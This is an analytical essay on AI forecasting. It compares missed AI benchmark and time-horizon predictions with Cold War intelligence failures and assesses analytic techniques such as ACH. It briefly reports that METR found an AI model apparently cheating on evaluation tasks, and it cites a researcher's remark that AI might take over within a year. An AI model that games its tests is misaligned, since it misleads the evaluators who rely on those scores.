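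The panel missed more clearly on FrontierMath. Todd (2026) reviews his own forecasts as a panel member, along with other people's, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32 percent by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Respondents to AI Digest's survey had expected 40 percent by the end of 2025, so the panel was more cautious and less accurate despite having months more data.

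In the survey of April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80 percent time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

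AI has probably passed the two higher medians since then, but the size of the miss is uncertain. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported 50 percent horizons of up to 27 hours. In the spring, the leading models had 50 percent horizons of about 12 hours, roughly eight times the best 80 percent horizon. At the same ratio, a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours would imply an 80 percent horizon of 3.4 hours, which matches the experts' median. If the 80 percent horizon instead doubled every 3.6 months after May 8, it had reached nearly 11 hours by late November. The median superforecaster expected it to reach eight hours in 2028, and the median expert in 2030. The 3.4-hour estimate may well be too low, because METR's newer tasks seem to give shorter horizons. In October, Todd thought his forecast of six hours by the end of the year was on track.

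The change of tasks also makes it hard to grade Ajeya Cotra's forecast. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best 50 percent horizon by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called this much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66). Yet the 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to Cotra's median. If the newer tasks halve the horizons, as METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 suggest they might, 27 hours corresponds to 54 on the tasks that Cotra had in mind, well above the 80th percentile.

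The forecast that missed by the most years was about mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers published at leading conferences. Their median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems with million-dollar rewards, was about 2054. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and in September it seems to have solved a Millennium problem. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wider gap between AI's ability to answer hard questions with known answers and its ability to have new ideas.

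### Forecasts that were too high

The most careful record of a forecast that predicted progress too early is Lifland and Kokotajlo's assessment of *AI 2027*, which put overall progress at 65 to 75 percent of the predicted pace. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5, less than a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. But its revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

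The forecasters' published graph of AI time horizons contained an error. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as the graph showed, but 1.04 times as fast as a central path from the model behind it. A reader who relied on the graph would have expected faster progress than occurred, although the model was nearly right.

They also judged that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario predicted, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. Lifland and colleagues calculate that if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, the speed-up in November 2026 was five months ahead of the scenario. On that estimate, the forecast went from too fast to too slow on this measure in nine months.

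Public figures have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five. Only the prediction of Olympiad gold in 2025 had come true. The other four had missed: Geoffrey Hinton's on radiologists becoming obsolete, Dario Amodei's on AI writing 90 percent of code, Elon Musk's on AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's on AI agents joining the workforce that year. Five loud predictions are a poor sample, because people remember extreme claims. Todd is less critical of the heads of AI companies, arguing that when they said something would happen in six months, assuming it would take six to 18 months would have worked quite well.

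Some carefully worded forecasts have been about right. In January 2026 Cotra gave AI about an 80 percent chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20 percent chance of doing each of five harder ones. Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), reviewed the forecasts in August. AI had clearly or probably done three of the easier tasks, including the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad, and arguably one of the harder ones, a publishable mathematics paper. Planning a wedding for 100 guests was still far off. Those probabilities imply about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, so the forecasts look fine so far. Even so, Cotra thinks milestones are arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than expected.

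### Six causes

Most of these misses have one of six causes, and several have more than one. Nobody seems to have had a second group forecast the same questions under ICD 203, so the last column of this table is a judgment made in hindsight.

| Cause | Clear example | Could a tradecraft standard have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stale baseline | Company revenue in 2025 | Yes, by stating the age of the data |
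| Ignored trend | Cybench | Probably, by exposing the assumption |
| Wrong reference class | MATH in 2022 | Perhaps, if someone thought of a better one |
| New training method | FrontierMath before o3 | No, but it could have widened the range |
| Ambiguous question | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | Mostly, by defining the outcome |
| Hidden laboratory progress | GPT-4's score on MMLU | No |

Stale baselines are the easiest problem to fix. Intelligence analysts have to describe the age and quality of their sources, and anyone who did this for the revenue question would have noticed that the OpenAI figure was several months old. With the same habit, more superforecasters might have looked for Minerva in 2022.

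**Ignored trends** are harder to address. A key assumptions check would have required the pessimists on Cybench to state and defend their expectation that the trend would slow. But in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd often chose numbers halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was sensible but turned out too low. Good tradecraft could have led him to explain that choice without improving the forecast. The SWE-bench forecasters expected fast progress to continue, and their forecasts were too high.

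In the MATH contest, forecasters seem to have chosen the wrong reference class. They probably considered how hard the problems are for people, but the history of new benchmarks would have been a better guide. The researchers who predicted that AI would solve a Millennium problem in 2054 may have made the same mistake, since mathematicians had failed to solve those problems for decades. ICD 203's fourth standard tells analysts to consider alternatives, which gives them a reason to raise the better comparison but can't ensure that anyone thinks of it.

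A forecaster can account for a **new training method** only by setting aside some probability for one. Suppose a superforecaster who gave Olympiad gold a 2.3 percent chance had asked what could make that forecast wrong, and had allowed a 10 percent chance of a new method that would raise the chance of gold to 50 percent. (The 10 and 50 percent figures are invented.) The forecast would have become 0.9 × 2.3 + 0.1 × 50, or about 7 percent, which is three times as high. That would have been a useful warning to a planner, but gold would still have been a surprise.

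**Ambiguous questions** can leave a forecast's accuracy dependent on a scoring choice made after the fact. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that its time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model seemed to have cheated. eWeek (2026), a technology news site, reports a time horizon of 11.3 hours if those runs count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes, though the higher figure is beyond the range that METR considers reliable. The two figures differ by 4.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at METR's latest rate, so a forecaster's error about the scoring rule could be larger than their error about AI progress.

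Smaller ambiguities are common. In August 2023 GPT-4 scored 84.3 percent on MATH by writing and running code. Steinhardt had meant to forbid calculators, but one version of his question may not have said so, so it is unclear whether that score counts. It is also unclear whether Cotra's prediction about a mathematics paper came true, because AI had produced the proofs but perhaps could not write the paper well enough. ODNI asks analysts to be specific about the outcome. A reviewer who tried to settle each question in advance would catch many of these problems, but might not foresee a model that cheats in a new way.

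Tradecraft helps least against **hidden progress**. The forecaster who knew GPT-4's score did not reason better than the others on that question. Outsiders can adjust for a steady lag between private and public models. If private models are four months ahead (an invented figure) and time horizons double every 3.6 months, the private horizon is about 2.2 times the public one. But this correction fails when progress inside a company speeds up, as it seems to have done at Anthropic in 2026, which METR found out only by getting access.

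### The revisions of November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic led several forecasters to change their views sharply within two weeks. The best-documented change was at the AI Futures Project, where forecasts had first moved later. In April 2025, Eli Lifland's median date for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything was 2031. It moved to 2033 in July and 2035 in November, after the group corrected its model and evidence appeared that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. In April 2026, the group reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. By November, the whole group thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027.

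Others moved in the same direction. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said in an interview that AI might take over within six to 12 months. The interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

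Most of these people were reacting to the same report, so their agreement adds little evidence, and they may have reacted too late. A forecaster who can tell which way the next revision will go should make part of it now. Suppose someone gives superhuman AI by 2028 a 30 percent chance, and thinks a coming report has a 70 percent chance of raising this to 50 percent and a 30 percent chance of lowering it to 10 percent. Their expected forecast after the report is 38 percent, so they should already forecast 38 percent. Mowshowitz complains, roughly, that forecasters could have guessed what METR would find. Lifland's revisions are some evidence against this, because in 2025 they had gone the other way.

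Sceptics can also point out that the milestones now depend on work that nobody measures well. Naam argues that AI handles much shorter tasks inside OpenAI and Google than the public charts suggest. If so, the November revisions may be overestimates, like those about SWE-bench.

The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in the AI Futures Project's adjusted model is February 2027, so the first partial check will come soon. If none has appeared by then, that will be mild evidence for forecasts of 2028 or later, because that outcome is about twice as likely under them as under the model. However, outsiders may not be able to tell whether one has appeared.

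## What failures of technical intelligence show

For most of the Cold War, American analysts had to judge weapons programmes that other governments were hiding, and politicians wanted dates and numbers from them. People now trying to work out what AI companies have built are in much the same position. Many of the Cold War estimates are now public, along with a good deal of evidence about what those governments were doing.

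Four well-known intelligence failures involved different kinds of error. Analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb later than it came, and they predicted more Soviet missiles than were built. They gave no warning of India's nuclear tests in 1998, and in 2002 they were confident that Iraq had weapons that did not exist.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates had been forecasting it for almost three years, and Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces how the forecast changed:

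| Date of estimate | When the first bomb would arrive |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| August 24, 1949 | The same |
| September 20, 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 |

The last of these came three weeks after the test. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test, explains that an American aircraft had already picked up the fallout. The office's analysts had so little contact with scientific intelligence that they repeated the old date anyway.

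Their forecasts depended heavily on how much uranium they thought the Soviet Union had. Prewar geological surveys showed little high-grade ore there, and Western countries were restricting exports of the equipment needed to process it. But in January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in the Soviet zone of Germany reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure, in such quantities, was useful only for making uranium metal, and the shipments implied up to 60 tons of metal a month. In June 1947 the analysts acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large reactors, but they dismissed the idea because they estimated that the Soviet Union did not have enough uranium to supply them.

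The analysts also calculated a worst case, apparently by copying the American timetable. They thought the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942. The United States tested a bomb 31 months after that, and 31 months from June 1947 is January 1950, which the analysts called "the absolute lower limit". The Soviet test came four months earlier. Soviet scientists had help from captured German experts and knew from the start that a bomb could work. They also had information from spies inside the American project, which Burr says saved them a year or two.

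By July 1948 the analysts knew that they had underestimated the Soviet uranium supply. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) reported this to President Truman and raised the forecast of how many bombs the Soviets could build by 1955, but it did not change the forecast date of the first bomb.

A reviewer using ICD 203 would have approved of how the analysts described their evidence, laid out their assumptions and called a ten-year estimate "educated guesswork". However, the third standard also requires analysts to explain what follows if a crucial assumption is wrong. If they had seriously tried to do that for uranium, they would have gone back to the calcium evidence and probably estimated an earlier date.

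The CIA's head of scientific intelligence blamed the reliance on prewar geology. According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton instead blames the lack of a single command for atomic intelligence against the Soviet Union, like the one the United States had used against Germany. Technical expertise did not prevent misjudgment either. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, expected the Soviets to need 20 years to build a bomb, according to Houghton (2014) in *(W)Archives*.

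After the test, the CIA's director told Congress that the error was only "a few months". That understated the error even for the earliest date, and the "most probable" date was off by almost four years. Because the analysts had given two dates and no probabilities, he could choose which date to defend.

### The missile gap

The first successful Soviet test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), in August 1957, convinced many Americans that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead. In 1960 the intelligence agencies disagreed about how many ICBMs the Soviets would have ready to fire by mid-1961. The *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) list their forecasts as 50 from the Army and Navy, 150 from the CIA and 200 from the Air Force.

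In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers in a National Intelligence Estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Air Force intelligence dissented in the same document and put the number at about 50. The United States was ahead by then, and Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of documents and essays, conclude that the Soviets had deployed their first ICBM at only one operational site.

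Combining the 1960 forecasts would not have helped. Their median was 150, at least six times the September figure, and even the lowest was twice the top of the September range. All the agencies were working from the same few flight tests and rough guesses about factory capacity. They had also charted three possible Soviet programmes, setting out alternatives as ICD 203 now requires, but the real programme was smaller than all three. According to the September estimate, this was because Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better model.

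Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June treated this as fact. Meanwhile President Eisenhower, under diplomatic pressure, stopped flights by the U-2 spy plane for 16 months. The first fully successful satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. Even then analysts had to show that missiles were absent, which is harder than finding them, because any area without photographs might contain some. In September 1961 they had good coverage of a little more than half of the areas most likely to have missiles.

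Bird and Bird also blame self-interest, since the Air Force made the highest estimates and stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat. A more respectable reason, according to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, is that analysts sometimes leaned towards the most plausible worst case because an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate would only mean buying too much insurance. (The outside experts in the 1976 Team B exercise pushed in the same direction.) That insurance was expensive, though. After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States began or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once.

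British analysts had very similar raw intelligence but estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately than the Americans did, although the British did poorly on shorter-range missiles. Different assumptions evidently mattered, so better reasoning might have reduced the American error before the satellites arrived.

### India's nuclear tests

American intelligence gave no warning of the nuclear tests India conducted on May 11 and 13, 1998. Analysts did not expect a test soon, so there is no wrong date or number to grade. The Bharatiya Janata Party, which had taken office in March, had openly campaigned on making India a nuclear-armed state, but analysts assumed it would hold back as earlier governments had, since a test would bring sanctions.

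The retired admiral David Jeremiah, who led the official review, put much of the blame on this assumption. American officials had expected Indian politicians to behave as they would themselves, a mistake that intelligence analysts call mirror-imaging. India had also learned to hide its preparations. In 1995 American diplomats had used satellite evidence to talk India out of a test, which gave Indian engineers a good idea of what the satellites could detect. Jeremiah also found that the agencies collected more pictures than their analysts could study.

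### Iraqi weapons

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies wrote in a National Intelligence Estimate that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". They judged that Iraq, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade, and they had high confidence that its weapons programmes were continuing. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme.

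A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. UN inspectors had left Iraq in 1998, and the agencies had few good sources there. They based their claims about mobile biological laboratories largely on one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. In a passage quoted in Jewish World Review, the commission also said the agencies knew "disturbingly little" about the nuclear programmes of many dangerous countries.

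The analysts tended to read thin or ambiguous evidence as a sign of concealment, partly because they had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear progress before the 1991 Gulf War. When Iraq bought aluminium tubes, most agencies thought it wanted them for enriching uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy correctly thought the tubes were better suited to ordinary rockets. But nobody offered a general explanation of why Saddam Hussein might act as if he had something to hide when he did not, for example to worry Iran.

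The commission found no case of officials forcing analysts to change a judgment, but it described a climate that discouraged doubt. AI forecasters have now made a series of underestimates, and anyone who corrects for those could overestimate in a similar way.

### The causes compared

The ratings below are rough judgments based on the histories above.

| Cause | Soviet bomb | Missile gap | India | Iraq |
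|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing collection | Large | Large | Small | Large |
| Deception | Small | Large | Large | Some |
| Untested assumptions | Large | Large | Large | Large |
| Mirror-imaging | Large | Some | Large | Some |
| Pressure to agree | Little | Little | Little | Some |

In the missile gap case, analysts faced plenty of pressure, but mostly to favour their own service, and the agencies disagreed quite openly. The Soviet bomb case gets a low rating for deception because the Soviets relied on secrecy. Steury found that the analysts' confidence about uranium came from the old geological data, not from a Soviet trick.

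Untested assumptions had a large effect in every case. A key assumptions check, which is meant to catch them, would probably have helped most with the Soviet bomb and India, where analysts already had evidence against their view. In Iraq, good tradecraft could have lowered analysts' confidence, but without inspectors they could not have shown that the weapons were gone. Similarly, analysts could have given a wider range for the missile gap in 1960, but they needed satellites to get the number right.

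In 1983, a panel appointed by the head of US intelligence had already reached a similar view of the analytic errors after examining estimates that came before major surprises. *The Limits of Prediction* (Bobby W., 2019) reports that the panel found the worst errors came from forecasting a single outcome based on the prevailing wisdom, which produced a "prejudice toward continuity". That describes the estimates that dated the Soviet bomb too late and the failure to expect Indian tests, but not the missile gap, where analysts expected much more change than occurred.

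### Hits and misses across many estimates

Inquiries study failures, so their findings cannot show how often analysts relied on untested assumptions and were right. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, Smith admitted that when trainees asked for the estimators' score, his answer was "usually vague and unconvincing".

Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, worked out a score for one subject. He checked nearly 200 American judgments, made between 1957 and 1966, about whether foreign countries intended to get nuclear weapons, and found that close to 80 percent were correct. The *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* shows a sharp improvement (the number of judgments is in brackets):

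| Type of judgment | Correct, 1957–58 | Correct, 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| The country seeks or will seek nuclear weapons | 44% (32) | 84% (51) |
| It does not or will not | 64% (11) | 88% (105) |
| Positive judgments stated as certain | 43% (14) | 94% (31) |

Miller thinks the agencies improved because they learned from their early failures, and he finds several other explanations less convincing. New spy satellites cannot explain much of the improvement, because they were used to watch countries such as China and Israel, while the estimates that improved were mainly of Japan and American allies in Europe. The improvement also came before President Kennedy made nuclear proliferation a higher priority.

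This is encouraging for people who want AI forecasters to track their accuracy, but the evidence is weaker than the total of 199 judgments suggests. Many of the judgments concern the same countries, including 20 each on West Germany and Japan. The forecasts were also usually for ten years ahead, so few of those made in 1957 could have been checked by 1960. Analysts must have learned mostly from other things, such as judgments about what countries were doing at the time. About another fifth of the judgments were too vague for Miller to score.

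Other researchers disagree about which way the agencies usually err. Alex Bollfrass, in Good Authority, found that American and British estimates of nuclear programmes were right well over 90 percent of the time, and that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. But Koch, in *Weapons grade*, reports that political scientist Alexander Montgomery-Amo examined 16 countries and found that the United States had overestimated the programmes of nine. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, found that most forecasts of the spread of nuclear weapons were too pessimistic, and that independent experts were worse in this respect than intelligence agencies.

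These results may conflict less than they seem to, because counting individual estimates can easily give a different answer from counting countries or global forecasts. But they do mean that AI forecasters can't borrow a simple rule, such as always assuming that a secret programme is further along than it looks.

Bollfrass also found that analysts did worse on large and complex programmes, even when they had more information. They did better where international inspectors had stronger powers, because even inspectors who only check declared sites make it harder to hide work elsewhere. The finding about inspectors is a good argument for giving outside evaluators regular access to AI companies, even if that access is limited.

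### What AI companies know and do not know

Intelligence analysts often distinguish secrets, which somebody knows, from mysteries, which nobody can know yet. The number of Soviet missiles in 1961 was a secret, while whether India would ever build a bomb was a mystery for years. The historian Jeffrey Richelson, quoted in Miller's appendix, wrote that "not even the Indian government itself" could answer that question. The answer became a secret in the spring of 1998, when the new government decided to test.

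Before a company trains an AI model, it can't be sure what the model will be able to do. Even after training, the model may have an ability that nobody has tried out. A weapons programme has less of this problem, since its engineers usually know what weapon they are building. Outside evaluators can ask what a company has found and, with enough access, run tests the company hasn't thought of, but neither method reveals much about a model that does not exist yet.

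Anthropic and OpenAI provided a good example of a hidden ability on December 5, 2026, when they announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Outsiders who tried on December 4 to forecast when AI would manage this did not know that it already had, although the two companies and the US government did.

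There had been one public sign. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. An alert outsider might have treated this as a clue, as Cold War analysts should have treated the calcium. But the newer standards are designed to resist quantum computers, so the NSA could also have been worried about those, and the clue alone would not have justified a confident forecast.

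By disclosing the weaknesses, the companies also helped their competitors, who now know that there is something to find. Soviet physicists benefited in the same way from knowing that an atomic bomb could work. Forecasters should therefore expect the second company to reach a difficult result faster than the first, even if the first publishes no details.

### Estimating China's compute

Estimates of China's computing power are closer to traditional intelligence, because large data centres exist now and are hard to hide. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest. This compares two sites rather than two countries, but it suggests a wide gap.

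The conclusion that a Chinese company is unlikely to produce the next capability jump may well be right, but the analysts who expected a late Soviet bomb reasoned in much the same way. They started from a real shortage of good ore, assumed that export controls were working, and treated the resulting supply as a limit on progress. The Soviets made do with ore that was sometimes only 1 or 2 percent uranium.

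Chinese AI companies may also have a way around their shortage. In September, the NSA and two other American agencies warned that Chinese companies were running "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns against American ones (NSA, *News & Highlights*, 2026). Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It could help a company catch up with less computing power, though it seems less likely to produce an ability that no other model has.

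The uranium mistake of 1947 was to keep an estimate and explain away a result that contradicted it. A forecaster could guard against repeating it by using the compute estimate to predict how good Chinese models should be, and then testing the models. If they turn out much better than predicted, either the estimate is too low or compute matters less than the forecaster thought.

### The Five Eyes warning

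The closest thing to a public official estimate of AI capability in 2026 came from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On June 22 the agencies' leaders published a three-page statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). Its central forecast is that, within months rather than years, leading AI models will exceed the industry's current expectations and transform both attack and defence.

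The agencies say elsewhere in the statement that adversaries are already using AI to move faster, so the forecast must concern something more dramatic, which they do not specify. Readers could easily take the forecast to mean that AI-powered attacks were still months away. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* made a much more specific claim, reporting that models "capable of wreaking havoc in the cyber domain" were months from being publicly available. The agencies mention neither havoc nor a public release.

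As an estimate, the statement would score poorly under ICD 203. It contains no probability, confidence level or description of sources, and it mentions no alternative, such as defenders gaining more from AI than attackers. The agencies may have seen private models or secret reports of attacks, or they may have just extended public trends. A reader would trust the word "months" more in the first case, and the agencies could have said which it was in a source summary without revealing anything sensitive.

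The forecast is also very hard to score, because the statement provides no way to settle whether it was right. Less than six months later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced the cryptographic weaknesses, which presumably exceeded most of the industry's expectations. A defender of the agencies could count that as a success, but a critic could reply that the companies had reported no attack and no immediate danger to the public.

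A version that someone could score might read, with an invented probability and test: "It is very likely (80 to 95 percent) that by the end of 2026 the public will be able to buy access to an AI model that can take over a typical company's network without human help. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because we have tested two unreleased models, but only on simulated networks." The agencies would also need to define a typical network and say who would run the test.

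They were, however, advising company leaders rather than writing an intelligence estimate. They recommend installing security updates faster, limiting access to important systems, replacing unsupported software and rehearsing for a breach. They acknowledge that these actions are not new. Most would be worth taking even if the forecast were a year or two early, so vague timing does less harm here than it did in the missile gap, when the response was to build weapons. Timing still matters for the expensive actions. A hospital deciding whether to replace its old computers this year or over the next three years would need to know how likely the forecast of "months" was to be right.

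## Whether structured analytic techniques improve accuracy

Untested assumptions played a large part in the intelligence failures over the Soviet bomb, Soviet missiles, India and Iraq. Structured analytic techniques (SATs) exist partly to expose such assumptions, but an analyst can expose one without arriving at more accurate probabilities. Experiments are needed to find out whether SATs improve accuracy. Most existing experiments have tested Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) on invented crime or intelligence cases, so applying their results to AI involves some guesswork.

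### How ACH works

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, designed ACH to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. The full version has eight steps:

1. List all the possible hypotheses, worded so that exactly one of them is true.
2. List the important evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows. Work along each row, rating how consistent that piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
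4. Remove evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis whose total is closest to zero counts as the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical pieces of evidence meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. List future events that would support or undermine them.

Working along the rows makes it harder to build a case for a favourite hypothesis, because the analyst has to compare each piece of evidence with all the hypotheses at once. The fifth step is stranger, because it ignores all the positive ratings. Heuer took the idea from the philosophy of science, where Karl Popper had argued that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. This is true of general claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. But analysts mostly deal with particular cases,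 such as whether a country is building a bomb, where one piece of contrary evidence rarely settles the matter.

### A surprising test score

Suppose a new AI model scores 80 percent on a hard mathematics test where the previous best was 50. One hypothesis is that the model is much better at mathematics, and another is that its training data contained the test questions and answers. These could both be partly true, and a careful analyst would add that as a third hypothesis. The table gives an analyst's ACH ratings for five pieces of evidence and the probability of seeing each one under each of the first two hypotheses. All the numbers are invented.

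| Evidence | Rating: real gain | Rating: leaked test | Probability if the gain is real | Probability if the test leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model does nearly as well on new questions written after its training ended | 2 | −2 | 80% | 8% |
| Another company gets a similar gain from the same training method | 2 | 0 | 30% | 10% |
| The model's scores on other mathematics tests have hardly risen | −1 | 1 | 40% | 60% |
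| The company does not explain how it checked for leaked questions | −1 | 1 | 40% | 60% |
| Some of the model's correct answers come with faulty working | −1 | 1 | 40% | 60% |
| **Total of negative ratings** | **−3** | **−2** | | |

Under ACH, the leak is the more likely explanation, because its total is closer to zero.

For Bayes' rule, the analyst also needs a starting probability. Suppose that only one in five scores this surprising has turned out to be a real gain, so the odds start at 1 to 4. The first piece of evidence is ten times as probable if the gain is real, so it multiplies the odds by 10. The second multiplies them by 3, and each of the others by 2/3:

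(1/4) × 10 × 3 × (2/3)³ ≈ 2.2

Odds of 2.2 to 1 mean a 69 percent probability that the gain is real, so Bayes' rule and ACH disagree. ACH errs by giving the test on new questions only twice the weight of a weak sign such as the company's silence, though the test is far stronger evidence. It also leaves out the other company's result, which triples the odds, because that row has no negative rating. If the analyst also left that row out of the Bayes' rule calculation, the probability of a real gain would fall to 43 percent and the two methods would agree.

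Some versions of ACH do better on this case. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) used a version, modelled on a common software tool, that weights each rating by how credible and relevant the evidence is. A "very inconsistent" rating counts for 4 points if the evidence is high on both, and an "inconsistent" rating counts for 1 point if the evidence is medium on both. These weights change the totals to −4 for the leak and −3 for the real gain, which reverses the conclusion. But the result then depends on what the analyst means by "high" and "medium", and it is still a ranking, which a planner cannot use as a probability.

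Bayes' rule also depends on judgment. The analyst had to guess that a model with leaked answers would do well on new questions only 8 percent of the time. If the new questions closely resemble the old ones, 30 percent might be fairer, and the probability of a real gain would drop to 37 percent. Multiplying the numbers also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know which hypothesis is true. If the last three come from one underlying problem, they should count only once, and the probability of a real gain rises to 83 percent. But the calculation at least shows which estimate matters most, and the analyst could improve that estimate by testing the model on questions less like the originals.

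### Early experiments on ACH

The few early experiments that Artner and colleagues list had mixed results. In work that the Joint Military Intelligence College published in 2000, structured hypothesis testing made military intelligence analysts markedly more accurate in one experiment and had little effect in another. In 2004, researchers at MITRE found that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced confirmation bias, but only among people with no professional background in intelligence.

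The MITRE experiment, which Paul Lehner and colleagues published in 2008, had only 24 participants across four conditions, so Karvetski and Mandel doubt that either its positive or its negative findings would replicate. The experiment also doesn't show whether accuracy improved, because someone can become less biased towards a favourite hypothesis and still misjudge its probability.

### Fifty British analysts

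*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports the most informative experiment on professionals. It describes how 50 British intelligence analysts, with about 14 months' experience on average, reasoned. Half of them, chosen at random, had just completed their agency's training in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and had to use the technique. The others could work however they liked and took the training afterwards.

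The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a detained man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5, 20, 30 and 45 percent) and how common 12 characteristics, such as being employed or speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. They also knew which of these characteristics the man had. By Bayes' rule, and assuming the characteristics were independent within each tribe, the correct probabilities were 8, 15, 46 and 31 percent.

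| Measure | ACH | No set technique |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Average error per probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between how useful analysts thought each clue was and how useful it really was | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Both groups did badly. An analyst who ignored all the evidence and said 25 percent for every tribe would have had an average error of 13.5 points, lower than either group's. The ACH group's error was larger, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from about 2 points in favour of ACH to 11 points against it. With 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

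Only the last difference in the table is statistically significant, and it favours ACH. The technique made analysts much better at recognising which clues were informative, but this did not help them give more accurate probabilities. In the group without a set technique, people who judged the clues well also tended to give more accurate probabilities, while in the ACH group there was almost no such connection. The researchers suspect that going through the evidence row by row helps people evaluate each clue, but that adding up inconsistencies then wastes what they have learned. Adding up inconsistencies causes the same problem in the worked example above.

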